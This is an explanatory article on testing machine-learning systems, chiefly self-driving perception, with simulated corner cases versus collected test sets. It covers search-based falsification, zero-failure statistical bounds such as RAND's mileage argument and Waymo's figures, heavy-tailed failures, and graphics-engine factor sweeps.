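# Testing machine-learning systems with simulated corner cases instead of collected data

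## What is active probing, and how does it differ from a collected test set?

Active probing tests a machine-learning system on situations constructed to make it fail, usually in a simulator, and uses the result of each test to choose the next. The standard alternative is a collected test set, a fixed sample of real examples that people have labelled and held back from training. Both methods apply to any system that learns from data, though much of the work on probing concerns cars and aircraft, whose failures can kill people.

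Testing matters more for machine-learning systems than for conventional software because there is less to inspect. A reviewer can read the rules a programmer wrote, but a machine-learning system extracts its rules from training examples. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, argue that most earlier safety standards do not carry over, since they cover code and not the data or the learning process. They also describe a newer road-vehicle standard, known as SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), for hazards that arise without any fault. In these cases, the car does what its training taught it, but that is the wrong response to a situation nobody planned for. Reading the code won't expose such a hazard, but putting the system in that situation might.

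### The collected test set

To build a collected test set, a team gathers examples, people label each one with the right answer, and the team sets some aside before training. It then runs the trained model on those examples and averages the score. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) uses a typical dataset, from a self-driving competition run by the online-education company Udacity. A dashboard camera recorded two videos, one of 33,808 images for training and one of 5,614 for testing. Each image's label is the steering angle that the human driver applied at that moment, and a steering network's score is the average gap between its angle and the driver's. All the test images show sunny weather.

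For a model $h$ whose answers are simply right or wrong, the score is the share of mistakes on the $m$ held-back examples. Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, write it as

$$\hat{R}(h) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[h(x_i) \neq y_i]$$

where $x_i$ is an example, $y_i$ is its label, and the term in the sum counts 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Nobody cares about these $m$ examples for their own sake. The average stands in for the chance of a mistake on a new example, and it is a fair stand-in only if the test examples and the future ones come from the same distribution: each kind of situation must have the same probability of turning up in the test set as in use. (The probabilities with which situations occur in real use make up the system's nominal distribution.) Mohseni and colleagues accordingly keep the error rate on the test set apart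 from operational error, the rate at which a model errs once it is at work in the open world.

In an invented example, a detector must report whether a camera image shows a cyclist. The team collects images by driving around for a summer, labels 10,000 held-out images and finds that the detector errs on 2% of them. Forty of the images show a cyclist at dusk. If the detector missed all forty, they would account for only 0.4 of the 2 percentage points. None of the forty shows a cyclist in front of oncoming headlights.

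### The probing loop

*Scenic* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2022) argues that real data is slow and expensive to gather, and that for some corner cases, such as a car accident, collecting it may be dangerous or impossible. A simulator can produce rare conditions as easily as common ones, so it can supply more dusk scenes for testing the cyclist detector.

1. Describe a scenario, which is a situation with adjustable parameters. A cyclist crosses ahead of the car at dusk while another car approaches. The parameters are the height of the sun, the cyclist's distance and clothing, and the position of the oncoming headlights.
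2. Choose values. The sun is two degrees below the horizon, the cyclist is 30 metres away in a dark jacket, and the other car is far off to the left.
3. Simulate. Software computes the image that the camera would have recorded.
4. Run the system under test. The detector returns a confidence of 0.91, on a scale from 0 to 1, that a cyclist is present.
5. Apply the oracle, the rule that decides between pass and fail. Here a confidence of at least 0.5 is a pass. Nobody has to label the image, because the software itself placed the cyclist in it.
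6. Use the results so far to choose the next case, and return to the second step.

In the next round the tester moves the headlights closer to the cyclist, and the confidence falls to 0.62. With the headlights directly behind the cyclist it falls to 0.31, a failure. The tester then varies the conditions around that failure. The same headlights cause no failure at noon, and neither does dusk on an empty road. Only the combination does, which is typical of a corner case, where each condition is ordinary on its own.

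What steered this search was the number, not the verdict. Two passes in a row would have given the tester no direction, whereas a drop from 0.91 to 0.62 did. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, make this a formal part of the method. They define a cost $c(x)$ for each case $x$ and a threshold $\epsilon$, such that the system is safe exactly when $c(x) \geq \epsilon$, and the search then tries to make $c$ small. In the cyclist example $c$ is the confidence and $\epsilon$ is 0.5. For collisions a common choice is the miss distance, the closest that two vehicles come to each other. A tester without such a measure can only try cases at random, which is hopeless if failures are rare enough. (Algorithms usually do the choosing, and they differ a great deal in how.)

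The scenario also limits what the loop can find. If nobody had made the headlights a parameter, the search could have run for a year without producing the failure. Too much freedom is also a problem. Fremont and colleagues point out that twelve cars placed on a road at random will face sideways or overlap. Scenic, their language for writing scenarios, lets a tester specify the constraints a scene must satisfy and randomize the rest. A Scenic program of about 20 lines can generate scenes of bumper-to-bumper traffic.

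A simulated test is active probing only if it uses the system's performance on earlier cases to choose later ones. Ul Haq and colleagues generated a synthetic test set of 90 simulated driving scenarios that together covered every pair of settings, and they fixed the list without looking at how any system performed on it. VerifAI, a testing tool that Fremont and colleagues connected to Scenic, does active probing. It logs every simulated case with the system's performance, and its "active samplers" use the log to pick cases more likely to cause a violation.

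"Active probing" is a descriptive phrase, not an established term, so finding the literature requires other search terms. *Simulation-based testing* means only that the cases come from simulation. *Scenario-based testing* begins with descriptions of situations. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) traces this approach to PEGASUS, a German research project on automated driving, and lists four levels of description (functional, abstract, logical and concrete). They range from a plain sentence to a case with every value filled in. *Search-based testing* adds an algorithm that searches the possible scenarios for critical ones. *Falsification* means finding a case in which the system violates a stated requirement. The term is in current use, for instance in Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues' *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2026). Search-based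 testing and falsification are the closest to the loop described above.

*Adversarial evaluation*, the loosest of the names, covers any test with inputs chosen to cause an error, including images with changes too small to see. Mohseni and colleagues note that engineering guidelines class such changes as security hazards rather than safety hazards because, unlike dusk or headlights, they are made to exploit a system's weaknesses.

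### Three kinds of simulator

A graphics engine computes an image from a description of objects, materials, lights and a camera. It suits the cyclist detector, whose only input is an image. Engines made for other purposes can also work. Fremont and colleagues, for example, rendered road scenes with the video game Grand Theft Auto V.

An agent-based model simulates many actors that each follow their own rules, and events arise from their interaction. For example, a van stops to unload, a cyclist swerves around it, and the driver behind brakes late, although nobody scripted the sequence. The actors can also have their own goals. The University of Bristol's *Test Generation* page describes how researchers there teach simulated agents to find pedestrian safety tests for autonomous vehicles.

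A learned generator is a neural network trained on recordings to produce new, similar images, video or traffic. If it generates what happens next, researchers call it a world model. Engineers don't have to model dusk by hand, but they also have no written rules for how the generator produces it. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) surveys such generators for driving and identifies the difficulty that all three kinds of simulator face, which is obtaining scenarios that are both realistic and critical.

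Testers often combine them. An agent-based model can decide where everyone is while a graphics engine draws the view.

### One component or the whole machine

The detector's failure on one image is not enough to tell whether the car will hit the cyclist. Suppose the car is travelling at 50 km/h towards a cyclist who has stopped in its lane 40 metres ahead, and it needs 14 metres to stop once it brakes. If the detector misses the cyclist for three frames at ten frames a second, the car covers about 4 metres before braking and stops about 22 metres short of the cyclist. If the detector misses the cyclist for two seconds, the car covers 28 metres, has only 12 left in which to stop, and hits the cyclist.

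A component test gives one part of the system separate inputs and scores each output. A closed-loop test puts the whole system in an environment that responds to its actions. For example, when the system brakes, the car slows, and the next image shows a cyclist from the car's new position. An open-loop test of a complete driving system falls between the two. It scores the system's plans against a recording that stays the same whatever the system decides.

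Ul Haq and colleagues compared the two kinds of test on three publicly available steering networks, using the same 90 simulated scenarios for each. In the component test, a network passed if its average steering error on the images stayed below 2.5 degrees. In the closed-loop test, it steered a simulated car and passed if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane's centre. The two tests gave different results in 45.5%, 63.3% and 60.0% of scenarios, depending on the network. Their counts add up to 150 of 270 cases in which a network passed the component test but failed the closed-loop test. Only two cases went the other way, both on roads too short for the car to drift further. In one scenario the steering error was below one degree on every image, but small errors accumulated and the car ended up more than 1.5 metres off centre.

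The direction of that result is more instructive than its size, because the networks were weak drivers that failed the closed-loop test in 224 of the 270 runs, and a better system would leave less room for disagreement. But the cause of the disagreement is general. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that an open-loop test scores a system in the states an expert driver reached, while a closed-loop test scores it in the states it reaches by its own driving. For example, a network that has drifted left sees a view of the road that the human driver never recorded. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that open-loop tests cannot measure how a system interacts with other road users or whether it can recover from a mistake.

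Closed-loop tests have their own drawbacks. A single scenario took Ul Haq and colleagues up to 20 or 30 minutes on a desktop computer. Each test case is a sequence of events rather than a single picture, so the number of possible cases grows very quickly with the length of the run. The controller or the simulator's physics may also cause a crash even when the detector makes no mistake.

### Finding failures, estimating their rate, comparing systems

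People run tests for these three purposes, and a method that serves one of them well can be useless for another.

Suppose the search on the cyclist detector runs 200 cases and 60 of them fail. For a team that wants to repair the detector, this is a good haul. But 30% is not the detector's failure rate, because the search went towards the headlights on purpose. Had it spent longer near the first failure, the share would have climbed with no change in the detector. The definitions that Corso and colleagues give show why. Falsification asks for any case $x$ in which the system violates the requirement. The probability of failure is

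$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\big[\mathbf{1}[\text{the system fails in } x]\big]$$

where $p$ describes how likely each case is in the real environment. The definition of falsification has no $p$ in it. A search can therefore succeed completely and leave the rate unknown, unless the tester keeps track of how far it departed from $p$ and corrects for that. (Corso and colleagues also describe a task in between, finding the most likely failure, which uses $p$ but still returns one case and not a rate.) Nor does a successful search amount to a catalogue of failures. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) warns that falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure and leave the rest of the space unexplored.

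Unlike active probing, testing under natural conditions presents cases about as often as they occur in real use, so the share of failures estimates the real failure rate. But *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) describes it as inefficient and costly, with poor coverage of the scenarios where failures occur.

Collected test sets have a decent record at ranking detectors, which requires knowing which one errs less but not how often each errs in use. Researchers retrained the main image classifiers of the 2010s on ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that shares little with the standard ImageNet collection except its size, and the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, which reports this result, adds that accuracy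 figures do not carry over from one dataset to another, even between similar ones, and that rankings are less stable on benchmarks that combine many tasks to score language models.

Probing can easily bias a comparison between detectors. If a tester searches for cases that detector A gets wrong and then runs detector B on them, A will look bad because the cases were selected for its failures. A fairer design tests both detectors on the same cases, chosen without reference to either, or runs a separate search against each with the same budget.

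Even then, the ranking depends on the kind of test. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared driving systems' published scores on recorded scenes (open-loop) with their scores in a responsive simulator (closed-loop). For seven systems, the distance between planned and recorded path had no reliable relation to closed-loop performance. The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36, while the seven pairs of scores it prints give about −0.14, but with so few systems neither figure is distinguishable from zero. A newer open-loop score, which counts collisions, departures from the road and progress along the route, had a correlation of 0.90 across eight systems, though it still misplaced some of them. SafeDrive, a cautious system, came third on the recorded scenes but fifth in the simulator, where the scoring penalises driving too slowly.

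## Why do collected test sets miss rare failures?

Suppose that one road image in 100,000 shows a cyclist at dusk in front of oncoming headlights. A test set of 10,000 randomly chosen images has about a 90% chance of containing no such image, so a detector that fails on all such images can still get a perfect score. A bigger set helps, but rarer failures take more data to find, and for failures that kill people, the amount needed soon exceeds what anyone can collect before a system goes into use.

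### What a run without failures proves

Let $p$ be the chance that a system fails in one trial, where a trial may be an image, a mile or a flight. If the trials are independent, the chance of getting through $n$ of them without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. A long clean run is unlikely when $p$ is large, so it counts as evidence that $p$ is small. By the usual convention, a tester rules out any $p$ that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The borderline value satisfies

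$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, and so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a detector passes all 300 dusk scenes it is tested on, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails in fewer than about 1% of such scenes. Showing at the same confidence that it fails in at most one in a million would take about three million scenes without a failure.

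The formula also requires that the trials be independent, that they come from the nominal distribution, and that the system stay the same throughout. Images in a dataset are often not independent. The Udacity test images all come from one video, and neighbouring frames are almost identical, so they amount to far fewer independent trials than there are images.

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research institute RAND, applied this reasoning to road deaths. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance self-driving cars would have to cover without a death to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Injuries are far more common, at 77 reported per 100 million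 miles, so the same test for injuries would take only 3.9 million miles, or two months for the same fleet.

The 275 million miles are a minimum that suffices only if no one dies, and most good fleets would fail that test. A fleet with the human death rate would expect three deaths over that distance. A fleet with half that rate would expect 1.5, and would have only about a 22% chance of finishing without a death. Once a death has occurred, the tester has to estimate the death rate, which takes much longer. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating it to within 20% requires about $(1.96/0.2)^2 = 96$ deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Showing that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, takes 11 billion miles, which the same 100 cars would need five centuries to drive.

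The argument is older than the self-driving industry. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) complains that the RAND work doesn't mention its two predecessors in aerospace, one by Butler and Finelli and one by Littlewood and Strigini, from almost 25 years earlier.

### The mileage of a real fleet

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of it, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. That is nearly the RAND figure, but the RAND test also requires zero deaths, and Waymo does not report fatal crashes as a separate category because it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison. The national death rate also includes motorways, whereas Waymo compares its cars with human drivers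 only on surface streets.

The miles driven are strong evidence about less rare outcomes. Waymo's figures imply about 3 crashes causing serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers over the same distance. In three of its five areas, Waymo reports no such crashes, so the 3/n bound applies directly.

| Area | Miles through June 2026 | Upper bound from 3/n, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark, crashes per million miles |
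|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

In Los Angeles the upper bound is less than a third of the human rate, while in Austin it is only just below it. In Atlanta it is above the human rate, so the clean record there proves little. Human drivers would have had only about two serious crashes over that distance, and they would have had none about 15% of the time by luck. (The counts are Waymo's own. They start from crash reports that it must file with the American road-safety regulator, and the serious-injury figures also depend on police reports, which the company cannot always obtain in time.)

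So a large enough fleet can measure fairly rare failures without simulation, but only after passengers are in the cars. Waymo describes these figures as retrospective and uses other methods to decide whether a new version of its software is ready for the road.

Miles driven with an old version are also weaker evidence about a new one. The formula uses a single $p$, which assumes that every mile tested the same system, but a retrained network can respond differently to any image, including images that the old one handled well. Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, lists this among the threats to such calculations in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), part of the same mailing-list discussion. He writes that every software update, and every change in the environment where the cars operate, potentially invalidates previous experience.

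Waymo has described its fleet as driving over 4 million miles a week, which fits the rise in its total from more than 220 million miles at the end of March (Waymo, 2026) to 271.3 million at the end of June. At that pace, a software version used for four weeks gathers about 16 million miles. If no one died during those miles, they would show only that the version's death rate is below about 19 per 100 million miles, which is 17 times the human rate.

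The word "potentially" matters in Koopman's warning, though. If an update changes only how the car parks, the earlier miles are still good evidence about how it behaves at speed. Testers cannot judge from the mileage alone how much to discount those miles. They need separate evidence that the new version drives like the old one. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases because splitting them would leave too few for each. The pooled figure is fair evidence of whether the service has been safer than human drivers so far, but weaker evidence of whether this month's release is.

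### Small groups in a large test set

A similar shortage occurs inside any test set once somebody asks how the system does on a particular kind of case. Take a group that makes up 1% of 10,000 test images, which gives it 100 images, and suppose the detector gets 90 of them right. The standard error of that accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{100}} = 0.03$$

and the 95% margin is about twice as large, 6 percentage points either way. The true accuracy could be 84% or 96%. In terms of mistakes, the detector might fail on one image in 25 or on one in six. The same 90% measured over all 10,000 images would carry a margin of only 0.6 points, so a precise overall score can sit on top of very imprecise scores for the groups within it.

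The margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the number of images. Reducing it to one percentage point takes about 3,500 images from the group, and a team that collects at random must gather and label 350,000 images to find them. Combinations of rare conditions are even rarer. If dusk makes up 1% of the images and oncoming headlights appear in 1% of those, a set of 10,000 will contain, on average, one image with both.

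A team can collect more images at dusk, or generate them if it has reason to trust the generator. Either remedy works only for a group that somebody has already thought of. If nobody has noticed that headlights behind a cyclist matter, the team won't measure the system's performance on those images separately.

### Too many combinations to collect

Yuille and Liu (2018), in *Deep Nets*, argue that no dataset could be large enough for complicated visual tasks. They imagine a program that renders images of one object, with 13 parameters for things such as the camera's position, the lighting and the object's texture. If each parameter can take 1,000 values, the program can produce $1{,}000^{13} = 10^{39}$ different images. By comparison, a person sees roughly a billion images a year.

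Other objects multiply the possibilities because they can hide parts of the first one. *Visual Concepts and Compositional Voting* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) points out that the number of ways to hide an object is itself exponential. If an object has ten parts, and each is either visible or hidden by one of five other things, there are $6^{10}$ patterns, about 60 million. The paper shows a photograph of a monkey in a jungle, with a guitar pasted over the monkey. A neural network mistook the monkey for a human and the guitar for a bird, presumably because its training images included people with instruments and birds in jungles, but no monkeys with guitars.

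The figure of $10^{39}$ overstates what a tester has to cover. If 1,000 camera directions go once around an object, neighboring directions differ by about a third of a degree, and a detector will usually give the same answer for both. With ten values per parameter the count falls to $10^{13}$, and with three it falls to 1.6 million. It falls much further if a failure depends on only two conditions at a time. Thirteen parameters form 78 pairs, which at ten values each makes 7,800 pairs of settings, and a single image covers 78 of those. A few hundred well-chosen images could therefore cover them all, and the 90 driving scenarios that Ul Haq and colleagues used rely on the same principle. But nobody knows in advance how many conditions a failure requires. The headlight failure requires dusk and a particular headlight position, and it may also require the dark jacket.

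A more basic objection is that a random sample can estimate an average over a space without covering it. With 10,000 images, the margin of error on the detector's 2% error rate is about 0.3 percentage points, whether the world contains a million different images or $10^{39}$. Opinion polls work for the same reason. So as long as the sample really is random, the combinatorial argument doesn't undermine the average score. It does count against the idea that a good average rules out disastrous exceptions, and Yuille and Liu seem to be right about that. They propose that testers focus on the worst cases instead of the average, much as engineers look systematically for the weak points of an aeroplane.

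Yuille and Liu make an exception for tasks with little variation. They expect neural networks to do very well on medical images, for instance, because an organ's surroundings hardly change from one patient to the next: the pancreas is always very close to the duodenum. They also admit that a graphics program able to produce $10^{39}$ images does not solve the problem of testing on them. Rendered images offer little advantage over collected ones unless the tester has a good way to choose which ones to render.

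### Rarity and heavy tails

A task can have little variety and still have rare failures. Some types of tumour are rare, for example, however uniform the anatomy around them. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) lists medical diagnosis among the fields with this problem. The published version, *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024), defines the curse as dangerous events being so improbable that most of the available data contain very little information about them.

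Liu and Feng's proof concerns training, in which a network averages, over a batch of examples, the direction in which each example would shift its parameters. Suppose that dangerous events are a fraction $\rho$ of the examples, and that ordinary examples contribute only noise, which averages out to zero. Liu and Feng compare the plain average with one in which every ordinary example counts as zero. Both averages are correct in expectation. But if the size of an example's contribution is independent of whether it is dangerous, the plain average has a variance at least $1/\rho$ times as large. If one example in a million is dangerous, the variance is at least a million times as large. This independence is most plausible at the start of training, when the network's parameters are still random.

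Liu and Feng write that the variance grows "exponentially with the rarity". They define rarity as $-\log_{10}\rho$, where $\rho$ is the event's probability, so a one-in-a-million event has a rarity of 6. Each additional point of rarity multiplies the variance by ten. This growth is less severe than it sounds, because the variance is only inversely proportional to the probability.

To estimate a failure rate to within 20%, a tester needs to see about 96 failures, however rare they are. If a failure occurs once in a million trials, that takes about 96 million trials. Training on such rare failures is also difficult. According to Liu and Feng, the standard methods for unbalanced data can handle imbalances of less than about 1,000 to 1, but imbalances in safety-critical perception often exceed a million to one. The problem gets worse as a system becomes safer, because it produces fewer failures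 to learn from.

Counting near misses is one way to ease the shortage of rare failures in collected data, and the 2022 version argues that dangerous events should include crashes the car avoided. Milder signs of trouble are also easier to collect. According to that version, autonomous test cars in California disengaged about once every 50,000 miles in 2021, compared with one death in about 100 million miles for human drivers. Someone would still have to show that fewer disengagements mean fewer deaths.

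Even many rounds of testing and fixing can leave a system unsafe. Koopman (2018), in slides for a NASA workshop on autonomy, gives the example of two cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once per million miles and are each tested for a billion miles. The first car has 100 kinds of surprise, each appearing once per 100 million miles. Testing reveals every kind about ten times, and with luck the developer fixes them all. The second car has 100,000 kinds, each appearing once per 100 billion miles. Testing reveals about 1% of them, and fixing all of those only raises the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. A distribution has a heavy tail when, as with the second car, so much of the total comes from events that are individually very rare.

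Both developers see about 1,000 failures in the billion miles, so they can tell which situation they are in only from how often failures repeat. One developer keeps seeing the same 100 failures, while almost every failure the other sees is new. The share of failures that have occurred exactly once gives the standard Good–Turing estimate of how much of the failure rate comes from kinds not yet seen. It would be close to zero for the first car and 99% for the second. A team that is still finding mostly new failures after long testing shouldn't expect the next fix to help much.

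It is less clear whether real roads resemble the second case. Koopman's slide puts a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution", and his blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) says only that such a distribution "could" make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving and fixing failures as they occur. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) finds that a shifted power law describes the randomness in human and automated driving, especially at the extremes. Under a power law, extreme behaviour is far more common than a bell curve would predict. This supports Koopman's picture only in part, because extreme driving behaviour is not the same as a long list of separate failures in one car.

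Liu and Feng think the real problem is rarity, not the shape of the tail. They are right about measuring a failure rate, because the 3/n bound depends on the total rate and not on how many kinds of failure make it up. But the shape matters a great deal for repair, since Koopman's two cars have the same total failure rate and opposite prospects of being fixed.

### What only collected data can supply

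Real data contain things that nobody thought to model. Kalra and Paddock still consider extensive testing on public roads essential because conditions there are so diverse and unpredictable. Engineers can test an airbag in a laboratory because they know the conditions it will meet, but nobody has a comparable list for a city street. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) similarly criticises industry safety standards for their emphasis on reducing the risk from specifically identified hazards. Driverless cars operate in an open world, and experience with them has raised concerns well beyond those hazards.

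Koopman (2025), in *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?*, gives the example of a crash into an articulated bus. A simulator that contains only rigid buses will never produce one that bends. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman asks about a child in a yellow raincoat and red boots among reflections of red lights. Each element is ordinary, but it is hard to imagine anyone choosing those parameters before seeing the child. Once a camera has recorded such a scene, a tester can vary it in simulation. Koopman's 2018 post recommends something similar, using observed road data to hypothesise whole classes of unusual situations. Data collection can also be selective. Liu and Feng mention Tesla's "shadow mode", which compares what the human driver does with what the automated system would have done and picks out events of interest, though they note that the literature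 gives no details.

Collected data also reflects how often situations occur in the real world. A simulator can place headlights behind a cyclist a thousand times in an afternoon, but it cannot show how often that happens on the road. Importance sampling, which corrects for testing rare cases too often, requires that frequency, so someone has to measure it by observing real traffic. Extreme behaviour is the hardest to simulate accurately. Chen and colleagues report that driving models calibrated on real data often fail to reproduce realistic collision rates, largely because they represent rare, extreme behaviour badly.

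How often an event appears in collected data depends on where and when the data was collected. Waymo's cities get no appreciable snowfall, so its 271 million miles contain almost no evidence about driving in snow.

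## How does a graphics engine test a vision system?

A tester with a graphics engine can add snow by changing a setting, provided somebody has modelled snow. The setting is one entry in the scene file, the description from which the engine computes each image. In the notation of Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, the image is

$$x = R(\phi), \qquad \phi = \{V, T, B, C, L\}$$

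where $R$ is the renderer, $V$ holds the corner points of the small triangles that make up each object, $T$ the textures on its surfaces, $B$ the background, $C$ the camera settings and $L$ the lights. For each pixel, the renderer works out which surface the camera sees there and how much light that surface sends towards it. The vision system receives $x$ as it would receive a photograph, so nothing in the system has to change for the test. Rendering can be quick. The researchers at Meta and elsewhere who built *PUG* (2023), a family of test sets made with the Unreal game engine, needed about a second per image on one graphics processor.

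A graphics engine can automatically label the images it renders in more detail than a person could by hand. For *UnrealStereo* (2016), Zhang, Qiu and colleagues recorded the distance to every pixel and the outline of every object. After they labeled each object's material once, their software marked all the shiny and transparent regions in 10,825 pairs of images.

The label, though, describes the scene, including objects the camera can't see. If a van completely hides a cyclist, the file still lists the cyclist, and a test that only compares detections with the file will count a failure that no detector could have avoided. Testers therefore need a rule for what counts as visible. In *An Experience Report on Requirements-Driven Model-Based Synthetic Vision Testing*, Murschitz, Zendel and colleagues tested an aircraft detector and left out frames in which the other aircraft covered fewer than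 225 pixels, about 0.06% of the image.

### Changing one thing and keeping the rest

Suppose a detector misses 8% of the cyclists in photographs taken at dusk and 2% of those in photographs taken at noon. The light may be the cause, but the dusk photographs also show more commuters, who ride on busier roads and wear darker clothes. A collected set rarely contains two photographs that differ only in light. With a scene file, the tester can change only the light and render the same cyclist again. If the detector found the cyclist before the change and misses the cyclist after it, the change of light caused the failure.

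*PUG* gives the example of an elephant that a network recognises on a road but not in a museum. The elephant and its pose are the same in both images, so the background must have caused the failure. In a collection of photographs, both the animal and the background differ from picture to picture, so nobody can tell which of the two caused an error.

The inference holds only if nothing else has changed, which is harder to arrange than it sounds. *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021), a framework for finding the failures of image classifiers, used each background photograph to light the object in front of it. This makes the picture look natural, but changing the background also changes the lighting, and either could cause a failure.

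Leclerc and colleagues noticed that a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs recognised a coffee mug less often when the camera could see inside it. Mugs in ImageNet usually contain coffee, so the researchers suspected that the network was partly recognising the coffee. They wrote a control that filled the mug with any mixture of water, milk and coffee, and rendered the mixtures from the same viewpoints. The network gave the same answer for every liquid at only 20.7% of the viewpoints. Coffee made "coffee mug" more likely, water shifted the answers towards "bucket", and milk shifted them towards "cup" or "pill bottle". The experiment took one researcher less than a day. However, the network recognised this mug only 13.4% of the time even in an easy pose on a white background, so its answers may have been unusually easy to change.

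### A sweep of 125 images

A tester can vary several factors at once by choosing values for each and rendering every combination. For the cyclist detector, five viewpoints, five lighting conditions and five degrees of occlusion (how much of the cyclist a parked van hides) give 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 images. Varying one factor at a time takes only 13 images, one of an easy starting scene and four more for each factor. The invented figures below are the detector's confidence from one viewpoint, with 0.5 as the pass mark.

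| Cyclist hidden | Noon | Overcast | Sunset | Dusk | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| 15% | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| 30% | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| 45% | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| 60% | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.08 |

Single-factor tests would render only the top row and the left-hand column, and the detector passes all nine of those images. It fails on five of the other sixteen. Dusk alone costs it 0.12 in confidence, and hiding 45% of the cyclist alone costs 0.14. If the two losses simply added up, the detector would still have a confidence of 0.70, but it has 0.37. The shortfall is the interaction between the two factors:

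$$I = c(\text{dusk}, 45\%) - c(\text{dusk}, 0\%) - c(\text{noon}, 45\%) + c(\text{noon}, 0\%)$$

$$I = 0.37 - 0.84 - 0.82 + 0.96 = -0.33$$

The remaining 100 images repeat the table from four other viewpoints. They might show that the detector fails sooner when the cyclist faces the camera and has a narrower outline.

Leclerc and colleagues found an interaction between object size and background that testing either factor alone would have missed. Their classifier was generally very accurate on an orange shown at twice its normal size, but it failed when the enlarged orange appeared against one well-lit mountain landscape.

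A single image per combination of settings can mislead if the objects happen to be placed awkwardly. *BYO-Eval* (2025), a method that builds such grids to test vision-language models (which answer questions about images), often renders five or ten images per combination, so the whole grid needs five or ten times as many images.

*PUG* contains both designs. Its animal set covers every combination of 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, three sizes, four textures and four camera orientations. That makes 215,040 images, which 64 graphics processors rendered in about an hour. Its ImageNet set has 724 objects and six factors with up to 64 values each. Every combination would come to about 6.6 billion images, or roughly three and a half years on the same machines. The researchers varied one factor at a time instead, which took 88,328 images and gave up any chance of seeing an interaction. (The other way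 out is to let an algorithm choose which combinations to render.)

### What sweeps found in older systems

Zhang and colleagues tested programs that judge distance from two cameras mounted side by side. Such a program finds the same point in both images and measures how far it shifts between them. If the shift is $d$, the distance is $z = fB/d$, where $f$ is the focal length and $B$ is the gap between the cameras. Matching is harder on shiny surfaces, because reflections move with the viewpoint, and on blank walls, because every patch looks like its neighbour. The researchers built virtual rooms to test these two hazards and two others, transparent doors and thin objects such as bamboo. They then made the surfaces shinier, blanker or more transparent in steps, at ten viewpoints each, and kept the rest of the room the same.

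Of the five programs, MC-CNN scored best on KITTI, a standard collection of real road scenes, where it got the shift wrong by more than three pixels on 4.5% of the image. Another program, CoR, was close behind at 4.9%. On the shiniest virtual television screen, MC-CNN's error rose to 59.6% and CoR's to only 27.6%, a difference that could not be predicted from their overall scores.

Real photographs supported the result only in part. Zhang and colleagues marked the shiny regions by hand in two collections of real images. In those regions, MC-CNN did worse than CoR on Middlebury's indoor scenes (37.2% against 30.5%) but slightly better on KITTI (21.2% against 23.4%). The correlations between virtual and real results ranged from 0.16 to 0.87. The researchers describe the correlation as strong, but with only five programs it has to exceed about 0.88 to be distinguishable from chance. Their renderer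 may also have contributed to the mismatch, because they mostly used the fast method of video games, which only approximates reflections, one of the hazards under test.

The sweep was more useful for explaining why results on two sets of photographs, Middlebury and KITTI, disagreed. On blank surfaces, a neural network called DispNetC had the smallest average error of the five on Middlebury and the second largest on KITTI. In the virtual room, it had the largest error on moderately blank walls and the smallest on very blank ones, because its error stayed level as the walls got blanker while the others' rose. Middlebury's surfaces may therefore be blanker than KITTI's. Researchers could not have inferred this possibility from the photographs alone, because nobody had measured how blank the surfaces were.

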